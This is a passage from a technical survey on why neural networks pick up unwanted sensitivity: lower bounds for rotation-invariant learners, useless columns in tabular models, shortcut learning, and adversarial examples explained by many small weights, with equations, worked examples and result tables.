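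With 1,000 inputs, such a method still has a loss of at least 0.5 after 500 examples. Comparing each column with the labels would usually identify the right column after about fifteen examples, because a wrong column agrees with each new label only half the time. But the bound falls to zero at $k=d$, where solving the linear equations gives the exact weights if the labels are noise-free and the examples are independent. Many practical datasets have more examples than inputs, so the bound left open whether the symmetry matters for them.

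Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024), in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, showed that it does once the labels are noisy. Their argument assumes that the input distribution is the same in every direction, as with independent normal inputs of equal variance.

1. Start from the original problem, in which the label depends on the first input alone, and consider all its rotated versions, in which the label depends on some other direction.
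2. A rotation-invariant method has the same expected loss on every version. Rotating the inputs changes neither their distribution nor the method's predictions.
3. Its loss on the original problem therefore equals its average loss when someone picks the direction uniformly at random.
4. No method can beat the best possible predictor for that random-direction problem. This predictor knows that the label depends on a single direction, but has to find the direction from the data.
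5. Its loss is thus a lower bound for every rotation-invariant method on the original problem.

To get a number, Warmuth and colleagues let the training set consist of $m$ copies of $d$ perpendicular input vectors in a random orientation, with fresh label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on each copy. The best predictor's excess error, meaning its expected squared error beyond the unavoidable $\sigma^2$, is then at least

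$$\frac{d-1}{d}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+m}.$$

The running example has $d=1{,}001$ varying inputs, about $m=10$ examples per input and $\sigma^2=1$, so the lowest excess error a rotation-invariant method can reach is 0.091. Ordinary least squares has an excess error of 0.1 in this setting, so standard training is already close to that limit. Weight decay can close the remaining gap. At its best strength it multiplies every weight by 0.91, which lowers the noise weights' contribution to the error from 0.1 to 0.083 but adds 0.008 by making the weight on $x_1$ too small. Weight decay could remove the weights on constant inputs with almost no increase in error because the gradient of the prediction loss didn't oppose their removal. Here the gradient opposes shrinking the noise weights as strongly, per unit of weight, as it opposes shrinking the useful one.

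Methods without the symmetry can reach a much lower error. Gradient descent on a model in which each weight is a product of two parameters reaches an excess error of order $\sigma^2\log d/N$, or about 0.0007 for the running example, ignoring constant factors.

The result depends on the assumption about the input distribution. If the relevant input had twice the spread of the others, a rotation-invariant method could pick it out as the direction of greatest variance. Real inputs have such asymmetries, so Warmuth and colleagues also tested whether ordinary networks use them. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on FashionMNIST and then doubled the number of inputs by adding random pixels. The accuracy of a fully connected network fell from 85 to 71 per cent, and its weights on the random pixels were almost as large as those on the image. A network with product weights in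 its first layer stayed at 85 per cent. They then added ten more inputs that directly encoded the correct class. The fully connected network still got 2 per cent of the test images wrong, while the network with product weights made no errors.

### Hard labels and true probabilities

Classification datasets usually record one class per example, with no visible noise term. A photograph's label is "cat", not "cat plus a random number". Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, proved that the gap appears here too. In their model the inputs are $d$ independent standard normal numbers, and the probability of class 1 is

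$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w^*\cdot x}},$$

where $w^*$ has length 1 and only $s$ nonzero entries. The learner fits a model of exactly this form by minimising cross-entropy, and has more examples than inputs.

Suppose first that each label is the true probability $p(x)$, which researchers call a soft label. The gradient of the loss for one example is

$$\big(p_w(x)-p(x)\big)\,x,$$

where $p_w(x)$ is the model's probability. At $w=w^*$ this is zero for every single example, so no chance correlation is left to fit. As long as the training inputs span all $d$ directions, the loss has no other minimum, and training recovers $w^*$ exactly. One can also see this without calculus: $\log\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}=w^*\cdot x$, so $d$ independent examples give $d$ linear equations for $d$ unknown weights. Rotation invariance costs nothing in this case.

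A hard label $t$ is 1 with probability $p(x)$ and 0 otherwise. The gradient at the correct weights becomes

$$\frac1N\sum_i\big(p(x^{(i)})-t^{(i)}\big)\,x^{(i)},$$

which is almost never zero. If $p(x)=0.7$, the difference in brackets is either $-0.3$ or $0.7$. It averages to zero over many draws of the label, but each example has only one draw. The difference has variance $p(1-p)$ and takes the place of $\varepsilon$ in the regression example. It correlates by chance with every irrelevant input, and cross-entropy falls when the model uses those correlations. For weights of length 1, the standard large-sample formula gives a typical irrelevant weight of $2.2/\sqrt N$. With 10,000 examples that is 0.022, about twice the value in the regression example, although nobody has added any noise to the labels.

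Ghosh and colleagues prove that, with hard labels, every rotation-invariant method has an excess risk of at least a constant times $(d-1)/N$. Excess risk is the expected cross-entropy on new data minus that of the true probabilities. The proof uses the same averaging over rotations but needs a different last step. For squared error, one can compare the best predictor with ridge regression, which is least squares with an L2 penalty. Cross-entropy has no equivalent comparison, so Ghosh and colleagues instead bound how precisely $N$ hard labels can determine the direction of $w^*$. In each of the $d-1$ directions perpendicular to $w^*$, an uncertainty with variance of order $1/N$ remains and adds an amount of that order to the loss. Stopping training early doesn't avoid the bound, because the weights are rotation invariant at every step.

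The best attainable excess risk for sparse problems of this kind is known to be much lower, of order $s\log d/N$. With $d=1{,}000$, $s=1$ and $N=10{,}000$, the two rates are 0.1 and 0.0007. Ghosh and colleagues show that training with the product form of the weights, and stopping at the right time, comes close to the better rate, but their guarantee also contains a term that doesn't shrink with more data. For weights of length 1, that term allows a squared distance of about 0.03 from $w^*$. In their simulations, averaged over ten datasets for each value of $d$, the excess risk of both methods grew with $d$ roughly in line with the two rates. The gap between the methods persisted when some inputs varied more than others, a case the proof doesn't cover.

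True probabilities are rarely available. In distillation, a network trains on the probabilities given by a teacher network, but these contain the teacher's own chance errors. Averaging several independent labels per example is more direct, and with $r$ labels it reduces the variance of the difference between the label and the true probability by a factor of $r$.

### Uninformative columns in tables

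Tables of measurements are a good place to look for these effects, because each column has its own meaning and many columns are useless for a given prediction. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared neural networks with methods based on decision trees, which split the data on one column at a time. The tree-based methods outperformed the neural networks on datasets of about 10,000 examples, even after both were tuned extensively.

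Removing the less important half of the columns hardly changed a tree-based model's accuracy, and a model trained only on the removed half did poorly. Most of the removed columns were therefore uninformative, not copies of others. Removing such columns narrowed the accuracy gap between the trees and a fully connected network, and adding columns of random numbers widened it.

Grinsztajn and colleagues then rotated the inputs at random. The fully connected network's accuracy stayed the same, as the theory requires, while the trees' accuracy fell below it. Rotation harms trees both by mixing useless columns into useful ones and by turning a simple rule such as "age above 40" into a condition on many inputs. To separate these effects, the researchers removed the less important half of the columns before rotating. The trees still lost accuracy, but less than before. Irrelevant columns therefore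 account for part of the trees' original advantage, and simple rules that depend on single columns account for another part.

Since then, researchers have developed tabular foundation models. These networks are trained once on a very large number of tables, often synthetic. They then receive a new labelled table as part of their input and make predictions for it without further weight updates. Their earlier training can encode the fact that columns are often useless, which a network starting from random weights lacks.

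Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, tested one such model, TabPFN, on synthetic tables with 1,500 rows and two informative columns. They added random columns until there were 512 in total. The model's ability to rank positive examples above negative ones stayed high throughout, and the two informative columns always received the most attention inside the network. Hu and Ghelichi speculate that both results arise because the model's synthetic training tables include uninformative columns. Their score measures only ranking, so it could miss small errors in the predicted probabilities.

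The results change with fewer rows. In *When Repeated Measurements Hurt Tabular Foundation Models*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested six models on a function of two inputs, measured with noise at 24 points. They added three and later eight columns that had no effect on the function. The table gives the median squared error at new points, for a function with a variance of 1.

| Model | No added columns | 3 added | 8 added |
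|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-v3 | 0.051 | 0.069 | 0.084 |
| TabPFN-v3.5 | 0.066 | 0.099 | 0.124 |
| LimiX-2 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.046 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.083 | 0.193 | 0.243 |
| TabDPT | 0.079 | 0.113 | 0.120 |
| TabFM | 0.138 | 0.182 | 0.211 |
| Random forest | 0.174 | 0.243 | 0.315 |

Only LimiX-2 was nearly unaffected by eight useless columns. The random forest, a collection of decision trees, had an 80 per cent rise in error even though it isn't rotation invariant. The two studies are compatible because chance correlations are larger in smaller samples. With 1,500 rows, a random column typically has a correlation of about 0.03 with the label, and the largest among 510 such columns is only about 0.08. With 24 rows, a typical correlation is 0.2, and the largest among eight columns is often above 0.33. With so few rows, no method can reliably tell a chance correlation of that size from a weak real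 effect.

More measurements at the same points increased the error of some of these models. When Liu and colleagues gave TabPFN-v3 64 measurements per point as separate rows, its error with eight useless columns rose from 0.084 to 0.259. Averaging the 64 measurements into one row per point lowered the error to 0.026, so the extra data contained useful information. One cause of the increase is that the model adjusts its attention according to the number of rows, as if each row were a new point. Resetting that number to 24 reduced the harm from useless columns but didn't remove it.

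### Where the theory stops

The lower bounds apply to networks with a fully connected first layer trained by plain gradient descent. Many modern networks have no such layer and are trained differently. Some transformers for tables first convert each column separately into a list of numbers, which ties the network to the original columns. In the rotation test by Grinsztajn and colleagues, the accuracy of one such transformer dropped below that of the fully connected network.

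A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, applies the same small filter at every position, so it depends on which pixels are neighbours. A rotation that mixes all pixels destroys that arrangement, so the bounds don't apply to the image network that Kim and colleagues trained with a random patch in the corner. Chance correlation still applies, because it requires only a finite sample and a loss that rewards fitting that sample. Shared filters also contribute to the sensitivity, because a filter that detects edges on an animal will respond to edges in the random patch too.

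Adaptive optimisers also break the symmetry, but this doesn't necessarily help. In their usual forms, Adagrad and Adam take smaller steps for individual weights that have had large gradients. In the linear problems that Warmuth and colleagues analysed in 2024, this made the methods fit the noise before the signal. In the running example, if all weights move at about the same speed, a noise weight has to move only about 0.01 to reach its chance value, while the weight on $x_1$ has to move about 1. Stopping early then leaves the model with most of its unwanted weights and only part of the useful one. Whether the same happens in deep networks is an open question.

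## Shortcuts: inputs that predict the label in training but are not wanted

A larger training set shrinks the chance weights described in the previous section, because the best possible predictor doesn't have them, but it doesn't shrink the weights on a shortcut. A shortcut predicts the label in the training data, so the best predictor for those data may depend on it, and more examples only determine its weight more precisely.

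Suppose the running example has one more independent input $n$ with unit variance, and the label is $y=x_1+0.5\,n+\varepsilon$. Here $n$ measures a scanner artefact that accompanies the label only in the hospitals that supplied the data. The weight on $n$ that minimizes expected squared error is 0.5. Training on 10,000 examples finds this weight with a typical error of 0.01, and training on a million reduces the typical error to 0.001. Leaving $n$ out would raise the expected squared error from 1 to 1.25. With cross-entropy, leaving out an input $n$ raises the expected loss by the conditional information $I(n;y\mid s)$ from the first section.

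A shortcut doesn't have to affect the label directly. Let $y=x_1+\varepsilon$ again, but suppose the model receives $x_1$ only through a measurement with an error variance of 0.25, while $n$ equals $x_1$ plus noise of variance 1. The measurement and $n$ are now both estimates of $x_1$, so the best predictor combines them, with weights of 0.67 and 0.17. Using $n$ lowers the expected error only from 1.20 to 1.17, but that is enough to give $n$ a permanent weight. The grass behind a cow, from the first section, helps a classifier in the same way.

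### A lower bound on an encoder's sensitivity

Rajput derives how much of this sensitivity must remain inside a network. The theorem splits the network into an encoder $\phi$, which turns the input into an inner representation, and a decoder $h$, which turns the representation into a prediction. The label is

$$y=w_s\cdot s+\rho\,w_n\cdot n+\varepsilon,$$

where $s$ holds the wanted inputs and $n$ the unwanted ones, all independent standard normal numbers. The vectors $w_s$ and $w_n$ have length 1, and $\rho>0$ is the strength of the unwanted influence. The decoder has a finite Lipschitz constant $L$, which means that its output moves at most $L$ times as far as the representation does. If the network minimises the expected squared error, then

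$$\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\,\|J_\phi(x)\|_F^2\ \ge\ \frac{\sigma^2\rho^2}{L^2}.$$

Here $J_\phi$ is the encoder's Jacobian. As in the first section, the left side approximates the average squared distance the representation moves under small input noise of variance $\sigma^2$.

The proof starts from the best predictor, $w_s\cdot s+\rho\,w_n\cdot n$, whose slope along $w_n$ is $\rho$. By the chain rule, that slope equals the decoder's gradient times $J_\phi w_n$, which is at most $L\,\|J_\phi w_n\|_2$. So $\|J_\phi w_n\|_2$ is at least $\rho/L$, and the Frobenius norm of $J_\phi$ is at least as large.

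The first step gives the exact sensitivity of the whole network, which follows from the predictor needing the input. The second step only divides that sensitivity between the encoder and decoder. An encoder can multiply $n$ by 0.01 if the decoder multiplies it by 100. With $\rho=0.5$ and $L=100$, the lower bound on $\|J_\phi w_n\|_2$ is 0.005, yet the output responds to $n$ with a slope of 0.5. Without a limit on $L$, there is no positive lower bound.

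The Frobenius norm also includes the response to the wanted inputs. Applying the same argument to the full gradient, which has length $\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$, gives a larger bound of $(1+\rho^2)/L^2$ on the squared norm. This bound stays positive when $\rho=0$, so a large total movement of the representation is not evidence of a shortcut. Only the intermediate inequality for $J_\phi w_n$ isolates the unwanted input. The bound is also loose. For a small image network with a measured $L$ of about 1.4, Rajput reports a bound 100 to 1,000 times below the observed movement.

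For an irrelevant input, $\rho$ and the bound on the network's response are both zero. The theorem also assumes that the network minimises the error over the whole distribution, which rules out chance weights, and that every input varies, which rules out leftover starting weights. It therefore doesn't cover the sensitivity described in the previous two sections.

### When the wanted input would be enough

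Networks also rely on shortcuts when the wanted input determines the label completely. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, reproduced this with a linear model. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is

$$x=(10z,\ y,\ \delta_1,\dots,\delta_{298}).$$

The shortcut $z$ equals $y$ in 90 per cent of examples and $-y$ in the rest, and the $\delta$s are standard normal noise. The second input is the label itself, so $z$ adds no information and counts as irrelevant under the first section's definition. After training with cross-entropy on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly, with a loss of about $10^{-9}$. On new data where $z$ equalled $y$ in only 10 per cent of cases, its accuracy stayed below 40 per cent even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

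The explanation involves the margin, $y f(x)$, which is positive when the prediction is correct and grows with the model's confidence. For two classes, cross-entropy is

$$L=\log\!\big(1+e^{-y f(x)}\big).$$

The loss falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so once every example is correct, gradient descent can keep lowering it by enlarging the weights. Earlier work showed that the direction of the weights then approaches that of the max-margin solution, the weights with the smallest L2 norm that give every example a margin of at least 1.

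Using the wanted input alone takes a weight of 1. The shortcut is ten times larger, so a weight of 0.1 on it adds as much to the margin, but it gets the conflicting examples wrong. The noise inputs can correct those. Suppose only five of the 1,000 examples conflict with the shortcut:

1. A weight of 0.3 on the shortcut adds 3 to the margins of the other 995 examples and subtracts 3 from those of the five.
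2. Each of the five now needs another 4. Their noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other, so noise weights with a squared norm of about 0.27 can supply this.
3. On the other 995 examples, these noise weights change the margin by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.52, which will usually leave them all above 1.

The total squared norm is $0.09+0.27=0.36$, compared with 1 for the classifier that uses only the wanted input. But on a new conflicting example, the shortcut still subtracts 3 and the noise weights no longer help, so the prediction is almost always wrong.

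Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the wanted input if fewer than a tenth of the examples conflict with the shortcut, the shortcut's scale is large enough, and there are enough noise inputs. With $k$ conflicting examples out of $N$, the last condition requires at least $C\,k\log(3N)$ inputs, for a constant $C$ that the theorem does not specify. In the experiment $k$ is about 100, so its 300 inputs are enough only if $C$ is below about 0.37. The proof may therefore not cover the experiment, but the experiment shows the same pattern. Accuracy was about 90 per cent on new examples that agree with the shortcut and about 30 per cent on those that conflict with it.

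The noise inputs are essential here. Without them, both groups can have a margin of at least 1 only if the wanted input has a weight of at least 1, and the smallest such solution gives the shortcut a weight of zero. With them, the model can keep the shortcut without making training errors by fitting chance patterns, which also caused the unwanted weights in the previous section.

The loss also matters, because squared error would recover the right weights from the same data. Squared error is zero only when every example has a margin of 1. If there are more examples than weights, the only solution that gives every example the same margin uses the wanted input alone. Some of the changed losses described later rely on this principle.

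### Gradient starvation

The max-margin argument describes the solution that training converges to. The order in which a network learns its features also matters, because each feature it learns changes the gradient available for learning the others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for this effect.

With the two-class loss above, an example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to $1/(1+e^{y f(x)})$. This factor is 0.5 when the margin $y f(x)$ is 0, and 0.0067 when it is 5. Once a shortcut has given an example a margin of 5, that example contributes about 75 times less to learning anything else than it did at a margin of 0.

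Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, made this precise for very wide networks, whose outputs depend almost linearly on small changes in their weights. They split what such a network can learn into separate features, where feature $i$ has strength $s_i$ in the training data and the trained network responds to it by $z_i^*$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0,$$

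so that strengthening one feature weakens the final response to the other. They proved that this happens for two weakly coupled features of unequal strength when training uses cross-entropy with weight decay.

They also trained a network with 500 hidden units on two interlocking crescents of points. When no straight line separated the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After they shifted the points slightly to open a narrow vertical gap between the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to the data. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser didn't change this.

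Their best-known test, Colored MNIST, is weaker evidence. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and each digit is red or green. Ordinary training reached 91.1 per cent accuracy on the training data but 23.7 per cent on a test set where colour mostly indicated the wrong class. However, a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape predicts the label only 75 per cent of the time. Colour predicts it 80 per cent of the time in one part of the training data and 90 per cent in the other. The best predictor for these data would therefore follow colour whenever the two disagree, even without starvation.

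CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is a better test because hair colour itself decides the label. Most blond people in it are women, and blond men make up 0.85 per cent of the training images. A network trained in the ordinary way classified hair as blond or dark with 94.6 per cent accuracy on average, but only 40.4 per cent for blond men. This figure depends heavily on the training settings. Puli and colleagues measured 57.5 per cent for the worst-performing group on the same task, and 72.8 per cent when they chose the settings using that group's accuracy. They suggest that large step sizes and strong weight decay help by stopping the margins from growing.

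Puli and colleagues also point out that their linear problem violates an assumption of the starvation theory, yet the model still relies on the shortcut. Cross-entropy does produce a shrinking gradient, but this doesn't explain every case by itself, because examples that conflict with the shortcut keep large gradients. In the linear problem, those gradients mostly led the model to fit noise.

### Shortcuts as the fastest patterns to learn

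Two theory papers from 2026 examine which features a network learns first. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use the neural tangent kernel,

$$k(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x'),$$

which measures how much a training step on $x'$ changes the output at $x$. Its eigenfunctions are patterns over the inputs that a wide network learns independently of each other under squared error. The remaining error along a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, so patterns with large eigenvalues are the fastest to learn.

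For a linear network and data in clusters, they calculated these eigenvalues exactly. Let cluster $k$ hold a share $\pi_k$ of the data, with mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$ in every direction, and let the means be perpendicular. The eigenvalue for the direction of $\mu_k$, and the size of the weight that the trained network gives that direction, are

$$\lambda_k=V+\pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2,\qquad |w_k|=\frac{\pi_k\|\mu_k\|}{V+\pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2},\qquad V=\sum_i\pi_i\sigma_i^2.$$

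In a dataset with a shortcut, the large clusters contain the examples that agree with the shortcut. Their directions have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner. These directions also keep larger weights after training converges, and the difference depends on the spread $V$. For example, four clusters could have means of length 1, with 45 per cent of the data in each of two clusters and 5 per cent in each of the other two. If $V=0.01$, the weights are 0.98 for the large clusters and 0.83 for the small ones. If $V=0.5$, they are 0.47 and 0.09.

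Lim and colleagues conclude that the preference for large margins can't be the only cause of shortcut learning. They prove that a strong enough penalty on the size of the outputs turns the cross-entropy solution into the squared-error solution, up to scale. In their data, that solution still favours the shortcut. This is consistent with the results of Puli and colleagues, because their wanted input had no spread within a class, so squared error could reach zero without the shortcut. When the clusters are spread out, no linear model fits the labels exactly, and the shortcut lowers the error just as the second estimate of $x_1$ did at the start of this section.

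They also tested a pretrained image network, ResNet-18, on CelebA and on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. In both, the shortcut label aligned better with the kernel's top eigenfunctions than the true label did. But they chose the shortcut labels from the trained network's predictions on test images. A network's kernel would be expected to align somewhat with the labels the network predicts, so this is weak support for the theory.

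### A shortcut against a harder rule

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) drops the linear approximation and analyses a two-layer ReLU network in which gradient descent trains both layers. Every input is $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $-x_1x_2$, which is $+1$ when the first two inputs differ, like the coin flips in the first section. A third input equals the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of examples, and the remaining inputs are noise. Each training step uses a fresh batch of examples, so the network can't memorise the exceptions.

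At first the network's weights on the shortcut and the wanted feature grow by the same proportion per step. Their growth also has an additive part, which is roughly $\sqrt d$ times as large for the shortcut, where $d$ is the number of inputs, because even a random unit responds a little to a single input that predicts the label. The shortcut soon dominates and produces large margins on the examples that agree with it. As in gradient starvation, these margins suppress the gradient for the wanted feature.

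If $\lambda$ is much smaller than $1/\log d$, the shortcut still dominates after enough training steps to learn the rule if the shortcut were absent. Accuracy approaches 100 per cent on examples that agree with the shortcut and zero on those that conflict with it.

With a larger fraction of exceptions, LaBonte and Muthukumar have simulations and a simplified calculation instead of a full proof. In the calculation, the wanted feature grows at a rate of

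$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda},$$

which is 0.40 for $\lambda=0.1$ and 0.09 for $\lambda=0.01$, so rarer exceptions delay the wanted rule by a factor of more than four. In simulations with 100 inputs and enough exceptions, the network eventually learned the rule and classified both groups correctly. Some of its units still responded mainly to the shortcut, so perfect accuracy didn't mean that the sensitivity was gone.

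Batch size may also affect how much a network relies on a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) models training as a competition between examples that strengthen different parts of a network. It finds that gradient descent on the full dataset mainly trains the part that detects the shortcut, while small random batches favour the part that detects the wanted feature. This result assumes that the two parts already exist and don't overlap, which is close to assuming that the network has separated the features. In experiments on Colored MNIST, smaller batches reduced reliance on colour. Adding random noise to the images increased this reliance, which fits the role of noise in the linear models above.

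### Confident predictions from a few pixels

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for shortcuts that people wouldn't recognise, unlike a coloured digit or a watery background. They define overinterpretation as finding strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to a person. Starting from a full image, they repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence, until only 5 per cent of the pixels remained.

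| CIFAR-10 images shown | Trained on full images | Trained on the same kind of reduced image |
|---|---|---|
| Full image | 95.2% | – |
| Selected 5% of pixels | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| Random 5% of pixels | 10.1% | 51.3% |

These accuracies are for ResNet-18. The network was slightly more confident on the selected pixels than on the full images. Four people who tried to classify images from the selected pixels alone were right 19 per cent of the time on average.

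On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the network Inception v3 needed on average only 9 per cent of an image to reach 90 per cent confidence. The pixels it needed were concentrated along the borders, although the object is usually near the centre. In a picture of a pizza, they traced the plate and the table. A new network trained and tested on 10 per cent of the pixels reached 71.4 per cent accuracy, compared with about 77 per cent for the original on full images.

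Carter and colleagues conclude that these pixels are valid statistical patterns in the benchmarks, because networks trained only on them do well on new images. But a network that had seen the full image chose which pixels to keep, so their positions may reveal its prediction. A new network could learn to read the prediction from the positions. The test with random pixels doesn't rule this out, but a test that kept the same positions in every image would. This problem doesn't affect the finding that the original network can make confident and usually correct predictions from a few pixels that mean nothing to people.

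The selected pixels were also specific to the network. A second ResNet-18, trained on the same data but starting from different random weights, classified only 25.8 per cent of the first one's reduced images correctly. Apparently, many different sets of pixels can predict the same labels, and the data don't determine which set a network will use.

### Removing a cue inside the network

In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) studied where in a network a visual cue can still be removed. They used Waterbirds and UrbanCars, a similar dataset in which the background and a second object both act as shortcuts. For each image, they made a copy without the cue and ran both through the same classifier. One layer at a time, they replaced the internal values at the cue's location with those from the copy, then measured how much of the cue's effect on the prediction disappeared.

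In early layers, this replacement removed most of the effect. In 86 to 93 per cent of the image pairs, depending on the dataset and the network, it removed little at a certain layer and all later ones. That layer was typically 57 to 66 per cent of the way through the network.

Wang and Lu describe this as classifiers continuing to use cues after removal, which is easy to misread. The cue was present in the original image, and the later layers had already received information about it. When the cue is missing from the image itself, its effect is zero by definition, because that case is the baseline for their measurement. The experiment shows that information about the cue spreads to other locations, as expected in networks whose layers combine information from across the image. Masking a background region late in the network therefore won't remove the network's dependence on the background.

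### The cost of removing a shortcut

A shortcut is valid evidence as long as the relationship that made it useful still holds. In the extended running example, let $\rho'$ be the effect of $n$ on the label after deployment. A model with the trained weight of 0.5 on $n$ has an expected error of $1+(\rho'-0.5)^2$, and one that ignores $n$ has an expected error of $1+\rho'^2$.

| Effect of $n$ after deployment | Error using $n$ | Error ignoring $n$ |
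|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (unchanged) | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 (reversed) | 2.00 | 1.25 |

Using the shortcut is better as long as more than half of its original effect remains. The training data can't show whether it will.

Experiments on images show a similar trade-off. When Wang and Lu removed the shortcut from UrbanCars images before classification, accuracy in the worst group rose from 47.7 to 63.8 per cent, but average accuracy fell from 94.7 to 91.9 per cent. Accuracy on images where the shortcut had agreed with the label fell from 98.3 to 90.7 per cent. Some of that loss may come from the editing, because the classifier had not trained on edited images. On CelebA, Pezeshki and colleagues penalised the size of the network's outputs, which raised accuracy for blond men from 40.4 to 83.2 per cent but lowered average accuracy from 94.6 to 91.6 per cent.

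Pezeshki and colleagues add that gradient starvation can be useful when new data resemble the training data, because it stops a network from learning weaker features that might only fit noise. They attribute the harm to the network's failure to learn the wanted feature rather than to its learning the shortcut. On Colored MNIST, their penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7 to 68.4 per cent, but the network still responded to colour. When they erased the digits and left only the misleading colour, the network trained with the penalty was right 9.4 per cent of the time, the same as the ordinary network. Its predictions from colour were less confident, however, so the digit's shape could outweigh the colour.

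## How small unwanted weights make adversarial examples possible

After training, the model in the running example has a weight near 1 on the input that matters and weights near 0.01 on 1,000 inputs that don't. Each small weight is harmless by itself, but an attacker can use all of them at once by changing every input slightly in the direction of its weight's sign.

Suppose the attacker may change each input by at most $\epsilon$. A change $\delta$ moves the output of a linear model by $w\cdot\delta$, and

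$$|w\cdot\delta|\ \le\ \sum_j|w_j|\,|\delta_j|\ \le\ \epsilon\,\|w\|_1.$$

Setting $\delta_j=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)$ reaches this limit. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that this sum is the main reason adversarial examples exist.

Changing $x_1$ by $\epsilon=0.1$ moves the output by 0.1. The absolute weights on the 1,000 noise inputs sum to 8.4, so changing each of those inputs by $\epsilon$, with signs chosen to push the output in the same direction, moves it by 0.84. The 100 constant inputs, which still have their starting weights, add 0.24 if the attacker can change them. If the sign of each change is random, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical effect of the 1,000 noise inputs is $\epsilon$ times the L2 norm of their weights, or $0.1\times0.33\approx0.03$.

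If the sign of the output decided between two classes, an attacker who could change only $x_1$ would flip the prediction for about 8 per cent of test inputs. An attacker who could also change the noise inputs would flip it for about 63 per cent.

### Why test error barely changes

Ordinary test inputs behave like the random changes, so the test error depends on the squares of the unwanted weights. With $k$ unwanted weights of typical size $a$, the excess error is $E=ka^2$, while the attack moves the output by about $0.8\,\epsilon ka$. Eliminating $a$ gives

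$$\text{attack}\approx0.8\,\epsilon\sqrt{kE}.$$

At a fixed test error, the attack's effect therefore grows with the square root of the number of noise inputs. If a model had a million noise inputs and the same excess error of about 0.1, the attack would move its output by 25 instead of 0.8.

More data also lowers the test error faster than it lowers the effect of an attack. With a million training examples, the excess error in the running example is 0.001, but the noise inputs can still move the output by 0.08, nearly as much as $x_1$ can.

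For a nonlinear network, the same calculation applies approximately to small changes, with the input gradient of the loss in place of the weights. The fast gradient sign method adds $\epsilon$ to each input where that gradient is positive and subtracts $\epsilon$ where it is negative. Goodfellow and colleagues used it on MNIST, changing each pixel by up to a quarter of the range from black to white. A linear classifier then misclassified 99.9 per cent of test images, and a network with hidden layers misclassified 89.4 per cent.

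They also trained networks on images with random noise of the same maximum size. The error under attack was still 86.2 per cent with one kind of noise and 90.4 per cent with another, as expected if random changes mostly cancel out. Random noise helped much more in Kindermans and Staats's experiments, but they used far more training images and much smaller attacks.

### Larger images

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) showed that having more inputs, as larger images do, can by itself make a network more vulnerable. With the usual scale of starting weights, each of the input gradient's $d$ entries is of order $1/\sqrt d$, so its L1 norm is of order $\sqrt d$. The proof covers fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks at the start of training.

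If every pixel becomes a block of four identical pixels, dividing each weight by four would keep the network's predictions and L1 norm unchanged. The usual random initialization only halves the weights, so the L1 norm doubles.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether this persists after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, then trained networks of equal size on each version. Test accuracy stayed the same, because copies add no information. The L1 norm of the loss gradient grew linearly with $\sqrt d$, which is eight times larger for the largest images than for the smallest. Attacks with the same limit per pixel also succeeded more often on larger images.

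Copying pixels creates directions in which the data never vary, because copies of a pixel are always identical, so some of this growth could come from starting weights that training left unchanged. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the vulnerability depended on image size in much the same way when the researchers scaled down large photographs from ImageNet.

They also found that training past the lowest training loss can improve test accuracy slightly while making the network much more vulnerable. During this extra training, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images.

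### Sensitivity without label noise

In the running example, the noise inputs get their weights because the model fits the label noise. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) describes a linear model that gets unwanted weights even when every label is exact. The model has fewer training examples than inputs, so the data don't determine all the weights.

Their inputs have one strong direction with variance $\gamma$ and $d$ nuisance directions with variance 1. The label is the component along the strong direction, divided by $\sqrt\gamma$ so that it has unit variance. The learner doesn't know which direction is the strong one. To keep the algebra exact, Ranade and Sahai give all $n$ training inputs the same strong component and make their nuisance parts perpendicular to each other:

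$$x_i=\sqrt\gamma\,\theta+v_i,\qquad \|v_i\|_2^2=d,\qquad y_i=1,$$

where $\theta$ is the unit vector along the strong direction.

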